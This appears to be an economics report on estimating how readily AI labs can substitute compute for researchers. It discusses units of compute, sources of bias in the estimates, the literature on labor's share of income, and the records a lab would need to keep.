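The data are better for operations, as Whitfill and Wu say of their own estimates. Chips have market prices and published speeds, while algorithmic efficiency and the size of secret training runs require guesswork. Operations also suit some research well, such as checking whether new training code runs without crashing, which a team can do with the same small model every year. But they are hard to accept as the unit for AI research in general. If the largest training run grows four to five times a year, it is 1,000 to 3,000 times bigger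 after five years, and it would be surprising if the best size for a test had not changed at all.

Forethought argues for a unit that accounts for better algorithms. In its view, the number of experiments limits researchers, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. For example, researchers testing a way to teach models to fix software bugs need a model that can already write reasonable code, and training one takes fewer operations each year. The weakness of this argument is that it holds capability fixed, while a lab trying to improve its next model may learn little from experiments on models as capable as those of three years ago.

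Whitfill and Wu propose counting near-frontier experiments because research on larger models should itself need more compute. This unit also fits the purpose of many lab experiments. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher says the most useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. A test that is tiny compared with the planned run may leave most of that uncertainty unresolved.

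Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the lab's compute. It also points out that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

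The invented lab shows how strong the historical argument is. With the number of researchers held constant, a CES function fitted to the lab's accounts gives a different change in research effort for each unit of compute. Research effort rises by about 52% over the year if compute is measured in operations, and nearly triples if it is measured in effective compute. It falls by 29% if compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, even though the lab spends 50% more on compute. To keep research effort level with so few experiments, the lab would have needed almost three times as many researchers. Years of such declines should visibly slow progress, especially if new ideas also get harder to find.

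Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. The lack of a slowdown only partly supports Forethought, because the index measures the capabilities of finished models, which depend on larger training runs as well as on better algorithms. The acceleration also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A new line of research can speed up progress for a while even if experiments are scarce.

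A leading lab's compute can also grow faster than the world's. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so if training runs grew four- to fivefold, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell by 25% to 40%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or about fourfold a year, which is close to the growth in training runs. If OpenAI spent a constant fraction of its compute on research, it could run about as many near-frontier experiments in 2025 as in 2023. Steady progress at such a lab is much weaker evidence against a compute bottleneck than steady progress would be if the number of experiments were falling every year.

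The remaining disagreement is about extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu include it in their model as a number, x, which multiplies the count of near-frontier experiments. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect the estimate of σ, because it makes experiments cheaper by the same factor at both dates. If x rises over time, the price of a useful experiment grows more slowly than the largest run. In the invented year, an x that rose fourfold would cancel the growth in training runs and bring σ back to 2.1. An x that doubled would give σ an impossible value of −0.2, because useful experiments would have become only 40% more expensive while spending on them rose by 50%.

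So Forethought's history could mean that near-frontier experiments were never essential, or that labs kept finding ways to learn more from small ones. In the second case, the improvement could stop. Small runs predict pretraining loss well, and Kaplan recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't predict how much reinforcement learning will add later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against 149 for o3, as Radar Digital reports. If more of the gains now come from later stages of training, labs may need larger experiments than they did when predicting loss was enough.

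On balance, the record counts against the strictest version of the near-frontier unit, in which x never changes and experiments have to grow as fast as the largest run, but it does not show that the needed size stayed constant or shrank. The right unit most plausibly lies somewhere between the operation and the near-frontier experiment, which is also the range where the two-date formula is least stable.

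### Observations that would favor one unit

Each unit has a σ that fits a single year of accounts perfectly, so distinguishing the units takes a second year in which the three prices move in a different pattern.

Suppose that in the lab's second year wages stay flat, the price of an operation rises by 30%, efficiency triples again, and training runs stay the same size. The σ estimated with each unit in the first year now predicts a different spending ratio, equal to 1.5 × (new w/r ÷ old w/r)^(σ−1), where 1.5 is the old ratio.

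| Unit | Price of a unit in year two | Predicted S | Researcher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1.3 times | 1.1 | 47% |
| Effective compute | 0.43 times | 1.9 | 35% |
| Near-frontier experiment | 1.3 times | 1.7 | 38% |

A fall in S would favor operations as the unit, because a lab with good substitutes faces a higher price only in that unit. The other two predictions are too close for ordinary bookkeeping to distinguish. The gap between them would widen if training runs grew fourfold again, because S would then reach 2.9 under the near-frontier unit and the researcher share would fall to 26%.

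The year 2026 may have been a useful test of this kind, since compute cost more to rent, algorithms improved and Anthropic's training runs perhaps grew more slowly. An economist would need the spending ratio and the size of the largest run for the same lab to use this test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides part of the necessary data, including figures on how the company allocates its compute.

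Whitfill and Wu suggest a related test that compares labs or years whose largest training runs differ in size. If the operation is the right unit, the size of the largest run should not affect research compute per researcher after controlling for w/r. If near-frontier experiments are the right unit and σ is 0.6, doubling the largest run should raise research compute per researcher by about 32% at unchanged prices. A proper test needs separate figures for research compute and training compute, but Whitfill and Wu had to assume that one was always a third of the other, so the two are linked by construction in their data.

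A lab could also directly measure how large an experiment must be to be useful. It would test a set of proposed changes to its training methods at several sizes and find the smallest size at which the changes rank in the same order as in much larger runs. Repeating this for each generation of models would show whether that smallest size stays constant, shrinks as algorithms improve, or grows with the largest run. The answer would probably differ between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and if so, no single price of compute would describe the whole lab.

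## Other reasons spending shares shift

Even with the right unit of compute and accurate prices, the two-date formula can give the wrong σ, because it treats the whole change in the spending ratio as a response to prices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track compute's share of their R&D spending as a sign of how much research AI systems are doing. It warns that the share could also rise because of larger training runs, changes in compute prices or wasteful use of compute. An economist estimating σ needs to isolate the response to prices, so every other cause of a change in the share, including automation, is a source of error.

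The size of the error follows from the spending equation. Let u be the change in ln S that would have happened at constant prices. The actual change is then

Δln S = (σ−1) × Δln(w/r) + u

and the two-date formula gives

estimated σ = true σ + u / Δln(w/r)

Anything that raises spending on compute relative to researchers at unchanged prices makes u positive. The estimate of σ is then too high if compute became cheaper over the period and too low if it became more expensive. The same cause can therefore distort two estimates for the same lab in opposite directions, since operations have mostly become cheaper while near-frontier experiments have mostly become more expensive. In the examples that follow, the price of compute halves and wages stay flat unless stated otherwise. Under those conditions, a 10% rise in S from a cause other than prices raises the estimate by 0.14.

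### New research methods

Technical change is "biased" if it alters the best mix of inputs at unchanged prices. Suppose a lab takes up reinforcement learning, and testing each new idea now requires a model to attempt thousands of practice tasks. Each researcher can use many more chips than before, so the lab wants more compute per researcher at any given price, which the CES function represents as a rise in γ. If compute got cheaper at the same time, the economist will overestimate σ. A move toward work that needs much thought but little compute, such as studying the inner workings of a finished model, has the opposite effect.

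The error can be large enough to make complements look like substitutes. Suppose the price of compute halves and S rises from 1 to 1.5. If methods were stable, σ is 1.58. But the same accounts also fit a σ of 0.5 if the price cut alone would have lowered S to 0.71 and new methods multiplied it by 2.12, bringing it to 1.5. Since S depends on γ/(1−γ) raised to the power σ, which is a square root here, γ/(1−γ) must then have risen from 1 to 4.5.

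| σ | S after the price cut alone | γ/(1−γ) needed to reach S = 1.5 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.58 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

A rise to 4.5 means that, at the lab's original mix, an extra unit of compute became 4.5 times as valuable relative to an extra unit of labor. If the price of operations falls 23% a year, it halves in a little under three years, so this relative value would have to grow by about 76% a year. That would be a fast change in methods, though not an absurd one in a field where algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year.

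A new method can shift spending either way, depending on σ and on whether it mainly improves the productivity of compute or labor. If new methods multiply the productivity of a unit of compute by A_K and that of a unit of labor by A_L, then u is (σ−1) × Δln(A_K/A_L). When σ is below 1, better tools for researchers raise compute's share, because researchers who work faster need more experiments. In the top row of the table, researchers would have had to become 4.5 times as productive relative to compute. A method that gets more out of each chip lowers compute's share, because the lab can supply the same researchers with fewer chips. Both effects reverse when σ is above 1 and vanish when it equals 1.

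Choosing a unit of compute involves an assumption about this bias. Measuring effective compute means assuming that better algorithms multiply compute alone, while counting operations means assuming that they favor neither compute nor researchers.

*Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) proved that the problem is general. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) explains that economists cannot work out σ from a record over time of output, inputs and marginal products alone. If there is no limit on how methods can change, a longer or more accurate record doesn't help.

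The CES case shows why. We can write research effort as

F = [(A_K × K)^ρ + (A_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Cost minimization makes compute's spending share equal to (A_K × K/F)^ρ and the researcher share equal to (A_L × L/F)^ρ. We can now pick any σ other than 1, which determines ρ, and solve for the two productivities:

A_K = (F/K) × (compute share)^(1/ρ)

A_L = (F/L) × (researcher share)^(1/ρ)

With these values, the function exactly matches the year's research effort and its split of spending. The next year has its own two productivities, which we can solve for in the same way. More years of data therefore can't rule out any value of σ, even if we measure research effort perfectly.

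To estimate σ, an economist has to restrict how methods can change or find price changes unrelated to methods. Studies that use a single country's history usually assume that methods favor neither input, or that they drift toward one input at a constant rate. The choice affects the estimate. In the US examples that Oberfield and Raval give, Ernst Berndt assumed no bias toward either input in 1976 and found a σ of 1, while later studies that allowed for bias found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

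Assuming a constant drift in methods would not help much with AI labs, because the price of computing operations has also fallen at a fairly steady rate. When methods and prices both follow steady trends, a regression can't separate their effects on compute per researcher.

New methods may also be a response to prices. Oberfield and Raval cite work by the economist Daron Acemoglu showing that input prices and σ can together determine the direction of technical change. If cheap compute led researchers to invent methods that use a lot of it, we could count those methods as part of the long-run substitution that Hicks described. A σ that includes them might be more useful for a ten-year forecast. But we can't tell from the accounts which methods researchers invented because compute was cheap and which they would have found anyway.

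### Growth in the size of the research program

Labs have grown much larger while computing operations have become cheaper, and a larger research program may use more compute per researcher even if prices stay the same. For instance, it may need larger experiments or have better shared software that lets each researcher launch more runs.

Suppose each doubling of the research program raises compute per researcher by 10% at constant prices. If the program grows eightfold while the price of compute halves, growth alone raises compute per researcher by 33%, which makes the estimate of σ too high by 0.41. A lab with a true σ of 0.8 would appear to have a σ of about 1.2.

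The near-frontier experiment is a special case of this problem. Suppose it is the right unit for the invented year, in which σ came to 0.6. Then the fourfold growth of the largest run raised S by about 72%, even with the price per operation held constant. An economist who counted operations would attribute that rise to cheaper chips and estimate σ at 2.1.

### Competition for researchers

Higher wages change the relative price of researchers and compute, but this doesn't in itself make the estimate of σ wrong. When investors put more money into AI, labs want to do more research, and they bid up the pay of a limited number of researchers. A lab that takes the new wage as given and keeps its old methods will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the formula then gives the right σ.

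The estimate goes wrong when labs compete for researchers because new methods have made researchers more valuable. Wages then rise at the same time as γ falls. In the extreme case, the supply of researchers and the supply of chips are both fixed, so labs can't change their mix however much they would like to. If wages rise by 25% and the price of compute stays the same, S falls to 0.8, and the formula gives

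σ = 1 + ln(0.8)/ln(1.25) = 0

The estimate would be zero even if the true σ were 2, because compute per researcher didn't change. If the supply of researchers and chips is more flexible, the estimate is above zero but still too low.

Rich labs also make wages hard to measure. Suppose a lab raises pay by 50% to keep its staff, but the economist relies on salary surveys that show no increase. If the true σ is 0.5, S falls to 0.58 and the economist estimates σ as 0.21. When compute is getting cheaper, missing a rise in wages puts the estimate further from 1 than the true σ, whether the true σ is above or below 1.

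The opposite mistake is to treat a rise in researchers' skill as a rise in their price. If average pay rose by 50% because the lab hired more skilled people, the price of a given amount of skill didn't change. An economist who counted the whole increase as a rise in w would get 0.68 instead of 0.5.

### Compute worth more than its price

A lab may be unable to get as much compute as it wants at the price it pays. For example, a long-term contract might limit how many chips it can get at that rate, so managers have to ration them among teams. An extra hour of chip time is then worth more to the lab than it costs.

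Let m be the value of an extra unit of compute to the lab divided by its market price. The lab behaves as if the price were m × r, although its accounts still show r. The spending ratio becomes

S = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ × (w/r)^(σ−1) × m^(−σ)

and u is −σ × Δln m. If m is 1.5 at both dates, rationing lowers S by the same proportion each time and drops out of the change, so the estimate of σ is correct. If m rises from 1 to 1.5 while the market price halves, a lab with a true σ of 1.5 appears to have a σ of 0.62. The lab has good substitutes for researchers, but it looks as if it doesn't because it couldn't buy the chips it wanted.

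The gap cancels only if it is a constant proportion of the price, rather than a constant dollar amount. Suppose a chip-hour is always worth $1 more to the lab than it costs. If the price falls from $4 to $2, m rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and the gap no longer cancels.

The end of a shortage can also distort the estimate. Chip rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If the increase only brought rents up to what chips were already worth to the labs, m fell as r rose, and the labs had no reason to change their mix of compute and researchers. Their compute bills would still have grown by 30%, so the formula would again give a σ of zero.

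Waste has the opposite effect from rationing. A lab with plenty of investors' money might let researchers run experiments that aren't worth their cost, which would put m below 1. If this became more common while compute was getting cheaper, the estimate of σ would be too high.

The full cost of hiring one more researcher can also exceed that researcher's wage, because a lab that makes a generous offer to a recruit may have to raise the pay of existing staff to match. A constant proportional gap between the two cancels here as well. If the gap widens, the lab hires fewer researchers than it would if the wage were the full cost, which raises S and makes σ look too high when compute is getting cheaper.

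### Slow hiring

A fast-growing lab can often rent chips more quickly than it can find good researchers. Suppose a lab with a σ of 0.5 raises its research budget from $100 million to $200 million in the year that the price of compute halves. It used to spend $50 million on each input and now wants to spend $83 million on compute and $117 million on researchers. It rents the chips at once but manages only half of the planned hiring, so its wage bill reaches only $84 million. S and the estimate of σ are then both 0.99. An economist would conclude that the lab was close to Cobb-Douglas, even though its inputs are clear complements.

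If chips arrive late and hiring goes to plan, the estimate errs in the opposite direction. A lab waiting for a new data center has too little compute per researcher, so it seems less able to replace researchers with compute than it is.

Lags can cancel, as gaps in prices can. If the lab is always 20% short of the researchers it wants, the shortage affects S equally at both dates. Bontadini and colleagues expect the lag in firms that adopt AI tools to persist, because the tools keep getting cheaper. If the price falls steadily, such a lag might settle at a constant size and have little effect on an estimate over many years. Comparing the years just before and after a sudden price change would be much riskier.

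### AI agents

AI agents now do part of the researchers' work. If a lab counts the cost of running them as compute, its reported compute share will rise even if prices and experiments stay the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI presumably spends less than that to run its own models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000 for top researchers. Suppose a lab spends $1 million a year on a researcher and $1 million on that researcher's experiments. Adding $600,000 of agent use to the compute bill raises S from 1 to 1.6. If the price of compute halved over the same period and the true σ was 1, the estimate would be 1.68. This would make it look as if the lab had replaced researchers with experiments,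 when it had actually bought another kind of research labor. Avoiding this mistake requires separate figures for agents and experiments, which Chan and colleagues also recommend.

### The dispute over labor's share of income

Economists have long argued over inferring substitution from shares and prices in whole economies. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) showed that workers' share of corporate income had fallen around the world since the early 1980s. The fall was about 5 percentage points over 35 years. Meanwhile, investment goods such as machinery and computers had become about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods. The two trends would be consistent with capital and labor being substitutes.

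Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ from differences between 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of data, rather than from the global trends. Labor's share tended to fall further in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. A change in methods that affected every country equally could not have produced this pattern. The paper's preferred estimate of σ was about 1.25, and at that value, cheaper investment goods explain roughly half of the global fall in labor's share.

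Karabarbounis and Neiman also tested some rival causes. If companies had raised their markups, the gap between price and cost, profits would have taken a larger share of income and labor a smaller one, even with a σ of 1. If markups had risen most in the countries where investment goods became cheapest, the estimate of σ would have been too high, but allowing for markups barely changed it. New methods that made capital more productive could have caused a similar error. They calculated that this error was below 0.05 if such methods had spread across countries in the same pattern as overall productivity growth. The calculation relies on that condition because nobody observes the productivity of capital directly.

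An economist studying an AI lab can avoid the markup problem by comparing compute costs with labor costs and leaving profits out. The choice of accounts still matters. When Karabarbounis and Neiman measured labor's share of income across the whole economy instead of in the corporate sector only, its relationship with investment prices was no longer statistically significant.

Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, also compared countries but disagreed about the price of capital. Firms' decisions depend on the annual cost of using capital, which Karabarbounis and Neiman had assumed followed the purchase price of investment goods. Glover and Short argue that this is true only after an economy has finished adjusting. When investment goods become cheaper, households increase consumption gradually, and the annual cost of capital falls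 more slowly than the purchase price.

Data that begin late in this process would show a flat purchase price and a labor share that was still falling. A tiny price change would then seem to have had a large effect, and σ would look much further above 1 than it was. Glover and Short added consumption growth to their measure of the cost of capital, and their main estimates of σ averaged 0.973, statistically indistinguishable from 1. At 0.973, cheaper investment goods would have slightly raised labor's share.

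The same distinction applies to a lab that owns its chips. The annual cost of a chip includes the interest on the money tied up in it and the value it loses over the year. Suppose a $30,000 chip costs 10% in interest and loses 40% of its value, for a total of $15,000. If faster progress in chip design increases the loss to 50%, the annual cost rises to $18,000, although the purchase price hasn't changed.

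Oberfield and Raval studied the question in American factories, where labor's share had fallen by more than 15 percentage points. They estimated how easily individual plants substituted capital for labor by comparing many plants at one date, without assuming anything about how methods had changed over time. The average σ within plants was about 0.5. When capital gets cheaper, plants that use a lot of it also gain customers, which adds to substitution in the sector as a whole. Including this effect, σ for American manufacturing was 0.71 in 1987, and it only rose from 0.67 to 0.75 between 1972 and 2007.

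With σ below 1, cheaper capital should have raised labor's share in American manufacturing, but the share fell. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to biased technical change, which they define broadly to include automation, moving work abroad and shifts between industries. The timing supports this, because the fall accelerated while the contribution from input prices hardly varied. Slower wage growth after 1970 explains about a sixth of the fall.

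Their way of adding up plants is also useful for understanding a lab with several teams. In the simplest version,

σ of the whole = (1−χ) × σ within each plant + χ × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand measures how readily customers switch between plants' products when relative prices change. The number χ is 0 if every plant uses the same mix of inputs, and 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labor. Suppose a lab has two teams with equal budgets, one spending 80% on compute and the other 20%, so χ is 0.36. If σ is 0.5 within each team and the lab's willingness to shift work between them corresponds to a demand elasticity of 2, σ for the whole lab is 1.04. Although neither team can easily replace researchers with compute, the lab can by shifting work to the team that relies more on compute.

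This kind of shift is a true response to prices and belongs in the lab's σ. If managers instead expand the compute-heavy team because its research looks promising, the lab's spending will change in a similar way, but counting that change toward σ would be an error.

The widest review of the evidence on capital and labor also suggests that they are complements. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.5 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency to publish some results and not others. They detected the bias by checking the imprecise estimates, which should be too low about as often as too high. These tended to be high, which suggests that researchers had held back low ones.

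When Gechert and colleagues gave more weight to the methods they considered better, the average fell to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reached no higher than 0.6. Two of their preferences were enough to produce this figure: comparing industries instead of countries, and using information on how firms choose capital as well as labor. They acknowledge that other economists might judge the methods differently. The correction to 0.5 is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on those preferences.

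They also found that the studies' assumptions about technical change had little systematic effect on the estimates. This is mildly reassuring, but Diamond and colleagues' result still applies. Each study had to assume some restriction on technical change to produce an estimate, and the different restrictions could all be wrong in the same direction.

The later evidence makes it unlikely that cheaper equipment caused much of the fall in labor's share in rich countries, though cheaper equipment may have done so elsewhere. Oberfield and Raval estimate a manufacturing σ of 0.84 for Chile and Colombia but 1.11 for India, whereas Karabarbounis and Neiman assumed the same σ everywhere.

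An AI lab whose compute share rises while compute gets cheaper shows the same pattern as the world economy did. The pattern suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes, but in American manufacturing a change in methods turned out to be the better explanation, and methods change much faster in AI research than in factories. The comparison that Karabarbounis and Neiman used to remove global trends would also be weaker for AI labs, because labs rent similar chips in the same market, so their compute prices differ less than the prices of investment goods do across countries.

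Small errors also matter more when σ is close to 1. Glover and Short's estimate was only about 0.28 below Karabarbounis and Neiman's, but it reversed the predicted effect of cheaper capital on labor's share. Forethought's guess for AI research, 0.83 to 1, is also near 1. In the invented lab, if the price of compute halved, a 22% rise in S from any cause other than prices would produce an error of 0.28 in σ.

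Publication bias is a particular danger with so few labs to study. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, so an economist who estimates one may discard it and try another specification. But if the true σ is close to zero, noisy data will often produce negative estimates, and discarding them would make compute and researchers look easier to substitute than they are.

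## The data an AI lab would need

Only the lab itself can see most of the figures needed to correct an estimate of σ. It knows which jobs ran on its chips, how much compute each team asked for and didn't get, and what it offered its latest recruits. With good records of these, an economist could test many of the rival explanations for a shift in spending instead of assuming they are wrong.

### A monthly record for each team

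The record should be monthly because prices and staffing change within a year. If the price of compute doubles on July 1, annual figures would show the average price rising 50% that year and 33% the next, but would not show how quickly the lab responded. The record should also cover each team separately, to distinguish changes within teams from shifts of work between them.

| What to record | Error it removes |
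|---|---|
| Chip-hours and operations used by each experiment | Mistaking a higher price for a larger quantity |
| Size of the largest training run, and an index of algorithmic efficiency | Choosing the wrong unit of compute |
| Marginal price of compute (the cost of one more chip-hour that month) | Relying on an old contract price that no longer affects decisions |
| Compute each team requested and received | Mistaking rationing for a lack of substitutes |
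| Research staff hours, by skill level | Treating better recruits as more expensive labor |
| Full pay including equity, for current staff and new offers | Missing a rise in wages |
| Compute for final training runs, as a separate entry | Counting a bigger release as more experiments |
| Compute for serving customers, as a separate entry | Counting sales growth as research |
| Compute for internal AI agents, as a separate entry | Counting automated labor as experiments |
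| Unfilled positions and chips on order | Mistaking a temporary shortage for the mix the lab wants |
| Each team's research area and main methods | Mistaking some changes in methods for a response to prices |
| Spending on data | Overlooking a third input |

Experiments and final training are hard to separate in practice. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a lab that puts most of its compute into one big training run and divides the rest among its teams. The teams try ideas in tiny runs, repeat the promising ones at a larger scale, and eventually add those that still work to the big run. A workable rule would count a run as final training if, when it began, the lab intended to release the resulting model. Researchers could enter a run's purpose when they submit the job. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could tag jobs automatically, and they expect labs already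 track compute closely to control costs.

To measure staff hours, Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts a researcher's screen activity into categories such as designing experiments, writing code and reviewing AI output. This would miss time spent thinking away from the computer. An estimate of σ needs less detail. It mainly needs to exclude people who build products and to give skilled researchers more weight. If senior researchers earned three times as much as junior ones in the first month, each senior hour could count as three junior hours throughout. Keeping the weights fixed prevents a later pay rise from being counted as more labor.

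Equity makes the wage, w, harder to measure. Suppose a researcher receives $400,000 a year in salary and $600,000 a year in shares, valued when the lab granted them. If the share price triples, the researcher collects $2.2 million a year, while the lab still records an expense of $1 million. Neither figure is necessarily the right w. If hiring someone equally good would now cost $1.5 million a year, the lab faces that price when it chooses between adding a researcher and adding chips, so the record should include new offers.

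### The cost of an owned chip

A lab that owns its chips pays no rent, so an economist has to work out what a year's use of a chip costs. Economists call this the user cost, and the standard formula is

user cost = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected relative price decline)

The required return is what the lab's money could earn, after inflation, in another investment of similar risk. Depreciation is the value a chip loses through age and wear compared with a new chip of the same type. The last term is how fast the lab expects the price of new chips of the same quality to fall relative to other prices. It raises the cost because a lab that buys now gives up the chance to buy the same chip for less a year later.

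The hypothetical $30,000 chip in the earlier example cost 10% in interest and lost 40% of its value in a year. Suppose 15 percentage points of that loss are depreciation and 25 are the expected price decline. Interest, depreciation and the price decline add up to a user cost of 50% of the chip's price, or $15,000 a year. If the chip runs for 7,000 hours a year, that comes to $2.14 an hour before electricity and the building.

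The last term, the price decline, should be added. The main formula in Bontadini and colleagues' preliminary draft subtracts it, but the calculation in their footnote implies that it should be added. Subtracting it here would give 10% + 15% − 25% = 0, which would wrongly imply that a chip rapidly losing value costs nothing to use.

Accounting charges are a poor substitute for the user cost. If the lab's accountants write off the chip evenly over five years, they record $6,000 every year, even as the cost of using equivalent new chips falls. An economist who took r from the accounts would therefore miss much of the fall in the price of compute. The charge is also lower than the user cost, but that alone might not matter, since a constant proportional error cancels when the economist compares two dates.

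The purchase price can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the price of the chip falls by 20% to $24,000, but the announcement of a much better chip leads the lab to expect a 35% decline over the next year instead of 25%. The user cost would be $24,000 × 0.60, or $14,400, only 4% less than before. A lab with a σ of 1 would use 4% more compute per researcher. An economist who valued compute at its purchase price would attribute that 4% increase to a 20% price cut and estimate σ as 0.18.

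When the other terms in the formula stay constant, the user cost falls at the same rate as the purchase price. Bontadini and colleagues also point out that in a competitive market, the rent on an asset equals its user cost. Market rents for the same kind of chip are therefore a useful check on the calculation, especially when expectations are changing.

### When a quota determines the price of compute

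The contract price a lab pays for rented chips may have little effect on its decisions. Suppose a lab signed a long contract at $2.00 an hour and the market price has since risen to $3.50. If it can buy more hours or sublet its spare ones at $3.50, using one more hour for research costs it $3.50, regardless of the contract price.

Renting cloud hardware on a long contract can resemble owning it. Bontadini and colleagues explain that under the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts, a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware counts as a lease that gives the user an asset, if the user bears the operating risk. A lab's monthly payments under such a contract reflect a past commitment, much like the purchase price of a chip it already owns.

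If the lab can neither buy nor sublet chips, its total compute is fixed for the time being, and managers usually give each team a quota. The quota's shadow price is the most a team would pay for one more chip-hour. It should replace the contract price when the quota limits what the team does, the team can't get more hours at the contract price, and its managers could still change its mix of compute and staff. If managers approve every reasonable request, the quota is only a planning figure, and the right price is the cost of supplying the extra hours.

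The queue for compute can be full even when the shadow price is low. A reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk describes research teams that receive a compute budget in advance and queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. A team gives up nothing by using hours within its quota, so it has reason to fill them even with experiments of little value. The shadow price depends on the value of the next experiment in line.

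A lab could find the shadow price of compute by letting teams trade researchers for chips. Suppose a team is just willing to give up a researcher for a year in return for 40 more chips, each running 7,000 hours. The team then values the researcher's year at 280,000 chip-hours. This gives the ratio w/r without using dollar prices. If the researcher costs $1 million a year, the shadow price of a chip-hour is $3.57.

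The economist has to use the shadow price of compute in the compute bill as well as in the relative price, w/r. In the earlier example of rationing, the estimate was 0.62 when the true σ was 1.5. The market price of compute had halved, but the shadow price fell by only 25%, and compute per researcher rose by 54%. Valued at the shadow price, the spending ratio S rises by about 15%, and the formula returns 1.5. Correcting w/r but leaving the bill at market prices gives an estimate of 0.09, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.62.

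### Reporting compute's share of research spending

To track automation, Chan and colleagues propose that labs calculate

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total R&D spending includes labor, compute and other costs. Chan and colleagues consider the figure easy to produce because labs already track it for budgets and taxes, but they acknowledge that it can rise for reasons other than automation.

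The capital share alone isn't enough to estimate σ, because many different spending ratios fit the same share. A lab might spend $60 million on R&D compute, $30 million on researchers and $10 million on everything else. Its capital share is 60%, and its ratio of total compute spending to researcher spending is 2. But if $35 million of the compute spending is for final training runs and $10 million is for AI agents, only $15 million is for experiments, so S is 0.5. If the lab doubled its spending on final runs, its capital share would rise to about 70%, but S wouldn't change.

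An estimate of σ has to exclude spending on AI agents, but a measure of automation should include it, because growth in that spending is part of what the share should measure.

Several of Chan and colleagues' other proposals would supply some of the missing data. They suggest reporting how many operations go to experiments, each stage of training, internal use of AI systems, and customers. They also suggest reporting each team's headcount, along with seniority and salaries. To estimate σ, a lab would also need to report equity, new pay offers, the marginal price of compute, and each team's unmet requests for compute. All of these data would have to cover enough price changes to reveal a pattern.

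*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed breakdown of R&D spending, based on a workshop with AI researchers and policy experts. Its categories include staff, AI tools, AI agents, synthetic data, data collection and compute. This breakdown would separate agents from other compute and show spending on data, but it would still need prices and a separate entry for experiments.

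Labs may not want to publish any of this. Toner and colleagues note that much of the information is proprietary. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of compute use as highly sensitive and suggest that governments could collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. These totals would be of limited use for estimating σ because they would blend price changes that reached different labs at different times. A lab could instead let an outside economist analyze its records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the estimate and its margin of error.

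### Finding usable price changes

Even a complete record can't show why a team changed its mix of compute and labor. For that, the economist needs a price change that has nothing to do with the team's research methods or its plans. Comparing teams that faced the change with similar teams that didn't then gives

σ = difference in the change in ln(K/L) ÷ difference in the change in ln(w/r)

Contract resets are one source of such price changes. If a lab pays for compute by the hour under a three-year contract, its price may jump on a date it agreed to three years earlier. Research methods are unlikely to change on exactly that date, so comparing the months before and after helps separate the effect of the price from the effect of new methods. This works only if the reset changes the price of an additional hour. If the lab pays a fee for a fixed number of chips, a reset changes its bill but may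 not change the marginal price. Teams may also prepare for a reset they know is coming, so the comparison should include months well before it.

Delivery dates for new clusters of chips are another source of data. A delay caused by a faulty electrical transformer is useful because, unlike the planned date, it doesn't reflect the lab's own demand for compute. Suppose a delay makes the shadow price of compute 40% higher for the teams waiting for the cluster than for comparable teams, and the waiting teams use 15% less compute per researcher. Wages are the same for both groups, so σ is the ratio of the log differences, 0.163/0.336, or about 0.48. This estimate describes the response over a few months, when teams have had little time to hire or change how they work.

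The economist can use changes in quotas only if managers don't base them on how promising a team is. Chan and colleagues list compute budgets among the possible measures of a researcher's performance, which makes sense if labs give more chips to their best people. Comparing teams with large and small quotas would then partly measure talent. Cutting every team's quota by 20% avoids favoritism, but it leaves no unaffected teams for comparison. The economist would have to compare teams whose shadow prices the cut affected differently, such as those with spare hours and those without.

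A lab could avoid favoritism by assigning compute budgets by lottery, giving some teams twice their usual compute and comparing their research output with that of the other teams. This would measure how productive extra compute is, but only indirectly how well it substitutes for labor. If compute and labor start with equal spending shares, doubling compute raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5, by 41% when σ is 1, and by 46% when σ is 2. To tell these cases apart, the lab would need to measure research output to within a few percent, which is probably beyond any current method. Much larger differences in budgets would make the cases easier to distinguish.

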